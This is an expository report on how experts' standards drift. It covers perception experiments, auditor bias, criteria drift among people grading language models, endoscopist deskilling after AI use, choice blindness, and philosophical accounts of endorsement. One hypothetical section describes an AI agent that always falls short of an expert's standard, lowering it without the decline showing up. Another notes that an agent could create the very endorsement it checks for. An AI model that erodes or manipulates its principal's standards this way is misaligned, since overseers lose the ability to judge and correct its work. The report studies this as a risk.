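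### Later tests of the effect

The strongest challenge so far comes from a replication of a 2022 experiment by Devine and others, which had found that young women judged more of the ambiguous bodies to be overweight as thin bodies became more common on the screen. Transparent Replications (2024), a project that reruns published psychology studies, had 201 women make 800 judgments each and estimated the key effect at 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.38 to 1.43. The original estimate, from 419 women, was 3.85. The project also published the original authors' response.

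The replication team don't regard this as strong evidence against the effect, because they found a flaw in the original design, which they had copied. The original researchers had set the boundary between "thin" and "overweight" images at a body mass index of 19.79, near the bottom of the normal range. The bodies that people found hardest to judge had an index of roughly 23 to 32, so they counted as overweight and rarely appeared once thin bodies dominated. The original researchers agreed that a better design would show more of these ambiguous bodies. But low statistical power usually produces a wide interval that still includes the original estimate, and the replication's interval stops well short of it, so the small sample is probably not the whole explanation.

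The effect may also depend on who is judging and what they are judging. Albrecht and Spektor report that it seems to occur in judgments of women's bodies but not men's, which a general rule about rare categories would not predict. A 2026 conference abstract by Ammalainen and Eppinger, *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cites earlier evidence that some people, particularly older adults, are not susceptible. The students in the seven experiments had an average age between 18 and 23, and many experts are decades older.

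Researchers have observed the effect in several kinds of judgment, but the original experiments still need more independent testing. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry in a public list of studies nominated for replication, calls for new data, ideally from laboratories. For this report, the ethics experiment is the one most worth repeating, because it was the only one in which participants were asked to make a considered judgment about a piece of written work.

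### Experiments on gradual misconduct

In those experiments, the judge tried to apply one standard while the cases changed. Other researchers have studied whether people accept misconduct more readily when it grows in small steps, a pattern called the *slippery-slope effect*. Such an effect would be closer to what Vaughan described at NASA, but the experimental evidence for it is poor.

The best-known paper on people who overlook someone else's decline is Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009). Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data in Gino's co-authored papers, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. Bazerman never had the raw data. In February 2025 he wrote on the project's site that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative experiment from the paper, that it had not confirmed the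 original results, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. Separately, an internal Harvard report concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, according to the Atlantic article *The Fraudulent Science of Success*. She denies wrongdoing, as Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an Academic Scandal* notes. This does not establish that the 2009 data were false, but with a failed replication and no co-author who can vouch for the data, the paper should not count as evidence that people overlook gradual decline.

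Other researchers could still use the design. In the first experiment, 76 people acted as watchdogs. They saw photographs of a jar of coins, each with somebody's estimate of its value, and approved or rejected the estimate. The jar always held about $10. For one group, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Watchdogs earned more by approving high estimates but risked a penalty if a random check caught them. Gino and Bazerman reported that the group shown the gradual increase approved 52% of the final six estimates, compared with 24% for the group shown the sudden jump.

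A watchdog who approves an estimate of $14 may believe it or may only want the money. In a second experiment, Gino and Bazerman therefore asked people for their own estimates after the sequence and paid them for accuracy. If the gradual group then overestimated the amount in the jar, their judgment itself would have shifted. An independent team could test professional standards the same way, by showing experts a slow decline in the quality of someone's work and then paying them to assess a new piece accurately.

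David Welsh and colleagues (2015) studied people's own misconduct by comparing gradual, abrupt and constant incentives to cheat. They linked gradual increases to *moral disengagement*, in which people persuade themselves that a moral rule does not apply to what they are doing. This is more like the behavior of Banja's nurses, who had reasons ready for breaking a rule they knew, than that of a judge whose perception has shifted. The experiments are therefore more relevant to how people excuse a small departure than to whether they notice one.

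Reeck and Ariely (2025) report six experiments in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, in which repeated dishonest acts could turn into continuous dishonesty. This would suggest that one lapse makes the next more likely, but some caution is warranted until other teams have repeated the finding. Ethics Unwrapped describes substantial evidence that both Ariely and Gino committed fraud in studies behind a 2012 paper. Both deny it, and the evidence does not concern the 2025 experiments.

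### Auditors who believe they are independent

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, proposed *moral seduction theory* to explain how professionals' judgment can slip without their noticing. Their main example is the auditor, an accountant who certifies that a company's published accounts are fair. Investors rely on auditors to be independent, but the company hires them and pays their fees. Its managers usually want the accounts to look good, and the auditor's firm may lose the client if it objects.

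According to the theory, pressures to lean the client's way build up gradually, and most auditors don't notice them or make a decision to please the client. Each time, they believe they have reached a fair conclusion, so they can honestly tell critics that they are doing nothing wrong and dismiss worries about conflicts of interest as exaggerated by ignorant outsiders. Moore and colleagues conclude that an auditor's own assurance of independence deserves scepticism.

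An auditor might allow a client a generous reading of an unclear rule because the case for it is nearly as good as the case against. The next year the client asks for slightly more, and the request looks ordinary beside last year's accounts. The auditor never accepted figures that seemed false to her at the time. An agent trained on her files would find a sincere reason beside every approval, but these would consistently favour the client.

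Moore and colleagues support the theory with earlier research on motivated reasoning, people's tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it points to a conclusion they want. That research makes unnoticed bias plausible, but the accounting scandals they list are weaker support. WorldCom, a telecommunications company, had to cut its reported profits by $9 billion, which shows that its audits failed but not whether the auditors were biased, careless, deceived or dishonest. Waste Management overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion, and American regulators found that its auditor had conspired to hide accurate figures. The auditor therefore knew the reported figures were wrong, which is evidence against unnoticed bias as the explanation in this case.

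Moral seduction and range–frequency theory explain drift differently. If the cases an auditor saw had shifted her judgment, as in range–frequency theory, she could become stricter or laxer, depending on the mix. If the client's interests were influencing her, her errors should favour the client and should shrink when somebody else pays for the audit. An agent could look for this pattern if it knew who benefited from each decision. It would learn little by asking the auditor, because under moral seduction she would sincerely deny any influence. People can also give false explanations of their own choices in good faith, as described later in this reference.

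### From students to professionals

The dot experiments are the strongest evidence here that a person's standard can move against her will, but a student classifying dots after half a second has little to rely on except impressions. A professional can often consult a written rule, an earlier case or a colleague, and an editor can replay a recording. The effect is more likely where experts judge by overall impression, as the Duke scientists did when they scored research ideas. Even there, the experiments don't show that a shift produced in one sitting would last for months or survive the feedback and responsibility that come with a job.

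Experience might protect a professional, because the latest hundred cases are a small part of the thousands she has seen, but it might not if people compare each case mainly with recent ones. An experiment could test this by giving practising reviewers real proposals over several weeks, changing the mix for half the reviewers, and including the same few borderline proposals throughout. These anchor items, like those in the Duke study, would have to appear among the current work, because reviewers who judged them separately might return to their old standard.

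An agent can often check for a cause of this kind of drift by measuring whether the mix of cases has changed, provided it uses a fixed test and doesn't count the expert's own rejections. In the kidney study, by contrast, it was impossible to tell from participants' choices whether they were tired. If an editor begins to reject borderline articles just as obviously bad ones disappear, the changed mix may be the cause, or she may have deliberately raised her standard now that she has time to be particular.

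The agent may itself have changed the mix of cases the expert sees. If an assistant corrects every clear error before the editor sees an article, she will rarely see clear errors, and the ethics experiment suggests that she may begin to object to phrasing she used to accept. If the assistant then treats each new objection as her standard and corrects those phrases too, she may go on to object to still smaller faults.

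## Experts whose standards or skills changed while working with AI

An AI system may change the judgment of the people who work with it. In one study, software practitioners changed their criteria while grading a language model's answers. In another, after clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting precancerous growths, experienced doctors found fewer of them than before when working without AI. The practitioners may have changed their standard, but the doctors more likely lost some skill or attention, which an agent could easily mistake for a change of standard.

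### Nine practitioners grade a language model

Companies that build products on language models often have too many answers to check by hand, so they write automatic checks, some in ordinary code and some as instructions for a second model to judge the answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps people write such checks. EvalGen suggests criteria, the user grades a sample of answers as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

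Nine practitioners experienced in building such products tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The researchers gave them a model's answers for 100 tweets. The model was instructed to extract from each tweet up to three well-known entities that one could look up in a source like Wikipedia.

The participants needed criteria to grade answers, but they discovered many of those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues coined the term *criteria drift* for this. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. According to an earlier version of the paper, one of them, who had graded some answers before choosing any criteria, found rules that were missing from the model's instructions.

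Two participants had a "proper noun" criterion. At first they marked an answer as bad if any entity in it was not a proper noun. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied between answers, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

They may have learned what mattered. The model's instructions asked for well-known entities, and "proper noun" is only a rough approximation of that. Wikipedia has articles on coffee and inflation, so an answer that included one of them might have been good. People can easily overlook such cases when they write a rule in advance. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers often similarly adjust their marking schemes once they have seen what pupils write.

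But "most" is an odd way to correct that mistake. If "coffee" is acceptable, the rule should allow it in every answer. The relaxed rule accepts any answer with two proper nouns and a useless third item. According to the researchers, the two participants changed the rule because of how often the model produced proper nouns, which is no guide to what a user of the list would need. On this reading, they lowered their standard to what the model could produce. Range–frequency theory would predict a similar change, since an answer with one mistake looks acceptable beside answers with two.

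The second reading fits the reported trigger slightly better, but the task makes it hard to be sure. The researchers supplied the task, so most participants had no use of their own for the list and couldn't say how much a wrong entity would matter. One could test the two readings by showing the same people answers from a better model that almost always returns proper nouns. If they went back to requiring every entity to be a proper noun, their standard had probably been shifting to match the model's output. They had learned something about the task if they still accepted "coffee".

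One of these two participants also twice gave a bad grade to an answer they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. An agent checking those grades for drift would have found a steady standard, although the participant's judgment had changed. EvalGen would have favoured checks that reject answers the participant was willing to accept. The researchers know about the mismatch only because the participant was thinking aloud.

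Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting their criteria to the answers they saw, and new answers would keep arriving. They compare this to courts, which never finish defining their terms. But each participant had only one short session, so the study can't show whether the relaxed criteria would have lasted beyond that session.

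### What later studies add

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes people who evaluated a chatbot's answers over several rounds. Their evaluations drifted from round to round, and they merged separate criteria into a few intuitive judgments. They were more satisfied with long answers that had many references, even when the answers' credibility was doubtful. This looks more like erosion than deliberate revision, since few evaluators would defend counting references without regard to their quality.

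The largest study found people becoming stricter. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Visitors to this public website write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Across the 14 pairs that had many votes both early and late in the period, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, with an increase for every pair.

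The arrival of harsher voters doesn't seem to explain the rise, which was just as steep, at 1.90 points a month, when Chen and colleagues compared voters with their own earlier votes. However, they identified voters by network address, which several people may share. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had raised their expectations elsewhere. Harder questions don't seem to explain all of the rise either, since the share still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. But the log contains no prompts or answers, so the researchers could control only for features such as language, length and difficulty tags.

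When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. An agent that had learned only which of two answers people prefer would have stayed up to date, but one that had learned which answers they find acceptable would have become too lenient.

Across the whole site, voters called both answers bad 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the models had become much better. Voters seem to have judged AI by what it could generally do at the time. The two EvalGen participants may have done the same with a weaker model, which would explain why their standards fell while the Arena voters' standards rose.

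Chen and colleagues count voters as pickier whether they came to demand more or to notice more of the flaws that were always there. Noticing more real flaws is learning, so harsher votes that result from it are a revision. Whether demanding more is also a revision depends on the task, as it did for the editor choosing pitches and checking quotations. The votes aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

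### Nineteen endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the tool arrived. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies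 after the tool's introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

Before the tool arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

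Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, and the centres' workload and patients also changed during those months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

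Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American specialists, considers such differences between patients a major concern even after the adjustments. She also notes that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends examining the bowel while drawing the camera out. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. It found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after using it.

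The colonoscopies done with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients (186 of 734), which is also below the original 28.4%, though chance could explain the difference. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which such tools raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If this tool worked as well and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were searching less carefully even with the tool on.

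The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops, of 8.4 and 12.1 points. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the physician Shazia Siddique says that the best performers slipped the most. But unusually high rates tend to fall back by chance, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp (a growth of any type) measuring 5 millimetres or more.

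| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced doctors, any adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (during the same months as AI use) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced doctors, polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after AI was gone) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced doctors, same measure | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after AI was gone) |

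The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after using AI as before (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.76 to 1.12). The less experienced doctors did better while they had the tool, but showed no lasting gain or loss after adjustment for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why the Norwegian and Polish results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any reliance on it was ongoing, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A temporary effect could therefore appear in the Polish study but not the Norwegian one. The Norwegian measure would also miss a decline in finding very small growths. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the results may conflict less than the headlines "deskilling" and "no deskilling" suggest.

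A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, raises the concern that the tool may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones, because doctors in the study found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it. If so, the adenoma detection rate could rise without patients becoming any safer.

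### Lost skill, lost attention or a changed standard

If the AI tool caused the whole fall in adenoma detection in Poland, the doctors' practice eroded, but their standard need not have changed. Nobody decided that colonoscopies should find fewer adenomas, and the doctors would probably have been dismayed to see their figures.

A doctor's detection rate could fall by the same amount through a loss of skill, a loss of attention or a change of standard. A doctor who has lost skill looks as carefully as ever but no longer recognises a flat growth on the screen. One who has lost attention could still recognise it but is partly waiting for the AI tool to mark it. One whose standard has changed now thinks a quicker look is enough.

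Reduced attention seems the most likely of the three explanations. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to lose the ability to recognise adenomas within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies when they used an AI tool. A temporary loss of attention would also fit the Norwegian results.

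Attention can change even within a day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract from Montreal, reports that doctors using AI found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day and 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. A drop that recurs each day is unlikely to reflect a change in the doctors' standards.

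Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by asking doctors to examine, as carefully as they can, recorded colonoscopies that contain known adenomas. Doctors who had lost skill would still miss more than they used to. Those who had only become less attentive, or had come to accept a quicker look, should do as well as before. Withdrawal times and the doctors' own accounts of what makes an examination complete would help show which of those two changes had happened. The Bedford pilots' simulator courses were a similar test of skill.

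A lower detection rate could even reflect a deliberate revision of standards. The letter about the Japanese study questions the value of finding more tiny adenomas, and a doctor who agreed might reasonably concentrate on larger ones. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), as we would expect if doctors were mainly missing less serious growths. But the counts of advanced adenomas were small, and Budzyń and colleagues don't mention any doctor who reasoned this way.

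An agent that learns which growths matter by watching which ones a doctor removes may misinterpret the ones she leaves in place. She may have judged a growth harmless, or she may not have seen it. If the agent assumes she judged every growth she left to be harmless, it will learn to ignore the ones she now overlooks.

### When the agent causes the change it observes

Budzyń and colleagues' figures also show how an AI tool could appear beneficial by partly offsetting a decline it had caused. In the months after its introduction, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the tool and 22.4% without it, so it appeared to add 2.9 points. But detection with the tool was still 3.1 points lower than before doctors had it. If the tool caused the decline in doctors' unaided detection, it would look more useful in comparisons with unaided work as they grew more dependent on it. Budzyń and colleagues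 suspect that this has inflated the benefits reported in earlier trials. Zhou replies that someone would have to check, for each trial, whether the doctors working without AI had used it before.

Switching the tool on and off by date can't reveal this effect, because the same doctors work on days with and without it. Researchers would have to choose at random which doctors get the tool, then compare how both groups perform without it.

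An agent that learns a standard can get into a similar loop. Imagine an expert who requires work of quality 90 on some scale, and an agent that always falls 5 points short of whatever she currently requires. Each month she gets used to what she sees and moves a fifth of the way towards it:

new standard = old standard − 0.2 × 5

Her standard drops by one point a month. The agent updates its model of her and aims at the new standard, so the gap stays at 5 points and the decline continues. After twenty months she accepts work of quality 70. The agent has predicted what she will accept equally well throughout, so the decline can't be detected from the accuracy of its predictions. If the agent had kept delivering work of quality 85, her standard would have levelled off there.

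These numbers are invented, and none of the studies above followed an expert through such a loop, but parts of it already exist. Shankar and colleagues report that users increasingly want a model's instructions to improve automatically in response to the checks. If the two participants' relaxed rule became such a check, it would not prompt the system to remove the remaining useless entities, and people would keep seeing answers that made the relaxed rule look normal.

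*EPC* (2026) describes a protocol for measuring how an evaluator's preferences change as an agent adapts to their feedback. Its premise is that even an initially reliable evaluator can become entangled with the agent through repeated interaction. The protocol draws largely on research into language models acting as judges, so it offers little evidence about human experts.

To recognise its effect on an expert, an agent needs evidence from outside its influence. The most useful is a record of the expert's work from before the agent arrived. Without the first three months of data, Budzyń and colleagues would have seen only a tool that seemed to help. Experts who don't use the agent provide another comparison, since a change in the field should affect them too. Chen and colleagues similarly estimated each month's rise in harshness from other pairs of models and subtracted it, which reduced the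 trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. But this kind of correction would also remove a change that everyone had good reason to make.

A change in an expert's standards is not necessarily erosion just because the agent caused it. The EvalGen participant who found missing rules while grading learned them from the model's answers, and they may well have been good rules. A later part of this reference discusses whether an agent should treat changes it has caused differently from others. The agent can't consider that question if its record begins on the day it started work, because everything it has seen the expert do may already reflect its influence.

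## Asking whether the expert endorses the change

If an agent can't tell from the record why an expert's practice changed, it can ask her whether she endorses the change. *Reflective endorsement* means that she approves of the change after considering it, how it came about, and the earlier standard. Philosophers have long used roughly this kind of approval to decide which of a person's desires and habits are really her own. They were writing about freedom, responsibility and political legitimacy, but their accounts suggest questions an agent could ask an expert.

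### Frankfurt, Bratman and Christman

People can step back from their desires and want some of them, but not others, to move them to act. Frankfurt (2005) argues in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* that when someone accepts a desire in this way, he *identifies* with it and it becomes his own. Frankfurt imagines discovering in himself a sudden desire to kill his beloved son. He is horrified and does everything he can to keep it from affecting his behaviour. Although he has the desire, he doesn't really want to kill his son, and it doesn't give him even a weak reason to do so. Similarly, an editor who is dismayed each time she skips the audio clips, and is struggling to stop, has not made skipping them her standard. An agent following Frankfurt would ask whether she wants to be working this way.

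An expert could endorse the change too easily. Frankfurt says that a person can identify with something in herself by accepting it "in weary resignation" as well as by warmly approving of it, and he thinks that people identify with most of what they find in themselves by default, without noticing. He also holds that what matters is the stand a person takes now, regardless of how she came to be as she is. On this account, an editor who shrugs and says that she doesn't seem to apply the old standard any more has made the change her own.

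Her approval might also have no influence on what she does. Frankfurt's example is a willing addict, who is glad of his craving. The philosopher Scanlon explains that this addict only coincidentally wants to act on the desire he acts on. Similarly, an editor might approve of skipping the clips but actually skip them out of habit, and she would keep skipping them even if she changed her mind.

Michael Bratman puts more weight on time. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he describes people as reflecting on their motives, forming plans and policies in advance, and seeing themselves as carrying projects from beginning to end. "Check every quotation against the recording" is such a policy. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he says that plans settle practical questions about the future, and he counts stability over time among the norms of rational planning. This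 suggests that the editor's policy does not lapse just because she has stopped acting on it. An agent would ask whether she has changed the policy, and whether leaving the clips unopened fits her other policies, such as putting accuracy before speed.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman, unlike Frankfurt, thinks the history of an attitude matters. He imagines a woman who recovers a suppressed memory of being tortured by kidnappers and discovers that she is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because of that torture. If this discovery would make her disown her devotion, she is not autonomous with respect to it. Christman's condition is that a person would not feel deeply alienated from a trait if she reflected on it in light of how it arose. Being alienated from a trait means feeling constrained by it, as if from outside, and wanting to reject it. The agent would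 ask the editor whether she still wants to work this way now that she sees how she came to stop checking.

Christman originally required that the person did not resist the development of the desire, or would not have resisted it if she had paid attention to it (quoted in full in Mele 1993, *History and Personal Autonomy*). Christman now asks how she feels about the result, given its history. Suppose a publisher cut the editor's checking time, and she fought the cut but later found that the transcripts were accurate. She fails the original condition because she resisted the change, but passes the amended one because she is content with how she works now.

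The table gives the answers one would expect from an honest editor in each of the four cases from the beginning of this reference.

| Why she stopped | Does she accept working this way? (Frankfurt) | Has she changed her policy? (Bratman) | Would she keep the change, knowing how it arose? (Christman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She compared fifty transcripts with the recordings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She cut corners to get home by six | Yes, perhaps guiltily | No | Perhaps |
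| She developed a trained ear | Yes | No | Yes, if she could find out |
| The check dropped out of her routine | Yes, until she sees the log | No | Probably not |

An agent relying on Frankfurt's question would accept nearly every change, and one relying on Bratman's would reject the trained ear. Christman's question separates the cases best, but the editor can answer it only if she knows how the change arose, and in the last two cases she doesn't. His threshold is also too high for everyday work, because she could regret the missing checks without feeling deeply alienated from anything.

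Endorsement can also mean different things. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister notes that some theories require a person to want the desire that moves her, others require her to see it as a reason for acting, and others require only that she not be alienated from it. She argues that there are two distinct forms of endorsement. An editor may be comfortable with skipping the clips and still see no reason for it, so an agent should ask about more than her comfort.

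### When the new standard judges itself

An expert whose standards have slipped may use those same standards to judge the change. Until the accident, NASA's engineers would probably have endorsed their acceptance of damaged O-rings. An auditor under moral seduction would sincerely say she was independent.

It may not help to ask such people what they think of their own desires. In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson asked why these higher-order desires should have special authority, since a person could question them too, and stopping at any particular level seems arbitrary. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that his first answer, a "decisive commitment" to one desire, had been "terribly obscure". Hyun adds in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (1999) that higher-order desires may also result from indoctrination or manipulation.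 The editor's case is milder, but months of deadlines could have changed both her habits and her idea of a careful editor.

The best reply is that a person's standards needn't all change together. Christman asks only for piecemeal reflection, in which a person examines particular parts of herself without having to detach from her whole self at once. If the editor has stopped checking quotations but still verifies every date, prints corrections promptly and would be furious to be misquoted, she can judge the change by the standards she still holds. The agent can also show her how she used to handle particular articles. Vaughan found that NASA's engineers could see the direction of their decisions only in hindsight. Comparing the start of a change with its current state gives an expert some of that hindsight early.

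Asking an expert whether she endorses the change works less well when her colleagues have drifted with her, as the two Bedford pilots probably did, or when her other standards have slipped too. Someone who has also stopped verifying dates may find her old practice fussy.

### Explanations for choices people never made

An expert can examine a change carefully and still explain it wrongly in good faith. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People usually failed to notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

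Participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to choose. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but no more than 27% on the spot, even when the faces were dissimilar. Some people explained the choice by a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave a reason that fit their original choice instead, for example by praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones.

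Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found a similar effect with moral opinions, which people may care about more than strangers' faces. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Some statements were on a slip of paper that came away when the participant turned the page over, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of them to reversed statements.

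The reversals that participants missed had moved their ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants noticed reversals more often when their original ratings were more extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings of 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than others.

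*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried the method on work closer to an expert's. Fifty people chose the better of two AI-written answers. On a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it, without showing the one they had actually chosen.

| Study | What people judged | Swaps noticed at the time | Including those reported afterwards |
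|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Attractiveness of faces | 13% | At most 26% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| Hall and colleagues | Current moral issues | 49% | 50% |
| Wu | AI-written answers | 9% | Not given for each swap |

An agent therefore can't treat a fluent, confident explanation as evidence that the expert is giving her real reason. If the editor says she stopped checking because the transcripts are reliable, she may be remembering a decision or coming up with an explanation that fits the log.

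Professionals may be better at explaining changes in their own work than these participants were at explaining their choices. The researchers deceived people about what they had chosen, whereas an agent would show an expert a true record. The editor has thought about quotations for years, and familiarity may help. Among politically active participants in the study of moral opinions, those judging current issues noticed more reversals at the time than those judging abstract principles.

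A reason can also be good even if the editor has only just thought of it. If she now compares the transcripts with the recordings and finds them accurate, the change becomes a revision from that day, although it began as a lapse.

But people may come to believe a reason they invented. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that, seconds after an experimenter presented a rejected option as their choice, people liked that option more. Wu cites a study in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. An agent that asks the editor to justify a change she never decided on could therefore create the endorsement it is checking for.

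### Approval shaped by a deadline

People also come to approve of what they can't avoid. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called this *adaptive preference formation*, and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. An editor who no longer has time for the clips may decide that checking them was fussy and believe she reached this view freely. Stage magicians use a similar effect. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* notes that when a magician "forces" an option on spectators, they still report having chosen freely.

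Christman's condition would not obviously exclude the editor's approval. He rules out reflection influenced by things like drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves people unable to question what they were taught. A press deadline is much milder, but it could still change what an editor thinks of a tedious check.

Elster suggested that a preference that merely adapts to a constraint should reverse when the constraint is lifted, while one learned from experience should last. The agent can therefore ask the editor again in a quiet week. If she now wants to hear the clips, the deadline probably shaped her earlier answer.

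Adapting to a constraint can be sensible. An editor with half the time she used to have might reasonably drop whichever check catches the fewest errors. She might also say she would still check every quotation if she could. That answer is especially useful to an assistant, because it means she still holds the standard and lacks only time, and the assistant may be able to save her some.

### When the expert disowns a good change

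Reflection can also lead someone to reject what is best in her practice. Christman takes an example from Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*. Jude loves his cousin Sue but is still married and feels bound to be faithful to his wife. When he reflects on his feelings for Sue, he mistakes them for friendly concern for a relative. His jealousy and dread of losing her are a better guide to his feelings than his considered opinion.

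The editor with the trained ear could make a similar mistake. If she saw a log of several hundred clips she hadn't opened, she might feel ashamed, call herself lazy and go back to opening every one, even though she had been catching the misquotations just by reading. An agent that took her shame as proof that her standards had eroded would help her abandon a skill.

Asking an expert whether she endorses a change may do some damage. Christman describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her relationship. Her partner may be shaken even if she has decided to stay. Similarly, an agent that questioned every change in an expert's work could make her doubt habits that were serving her well.

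If the editor can't explain a change, the agent learns little about whether it was a good one. The agent would learn much more by testing her on the check-set described earlier, because the test shows whether she can find the misquotations and doesn't require her to explain how.

### How the agent should ask

These objections suggest that the agent should do more than ask the editor whether she meant to stop. It should first ask what checks a quotation has to pass before she approves it, and only then show her the log. Wu recommends that people who judge AI answers state their criteria before choosing, and the same order makes sense here. The editor can adjust her stated standard to fit the log if she has already seen that she opens no clips. If she says beforehand that every quotation must match the recording, she has described a standard that she still holds but isn't meeting.

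Next, the agent should show her real cases from before and after the change. It should pick them at random, because a few embarrassing errors would push her towards the old standard and a few pointless checks towards the new one. It should also give her the totals. If she checked 400 quotations last year and corrected 12 of them, or 3%, the chance that ten random quotations would include no corrections is about 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, so the examples alone would usually make the check look useless.

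The agent should then ask what explains the difference, and wait for her reason before suggesting any. Even a short summary of her view can be risky. In the study of moral opinions, the experimenter tried to prevent misunderstandings by restating each reversed answer as a question ("so you do agree that...?") before the participant explained it, but many participants accepted the restated view and argued for it.

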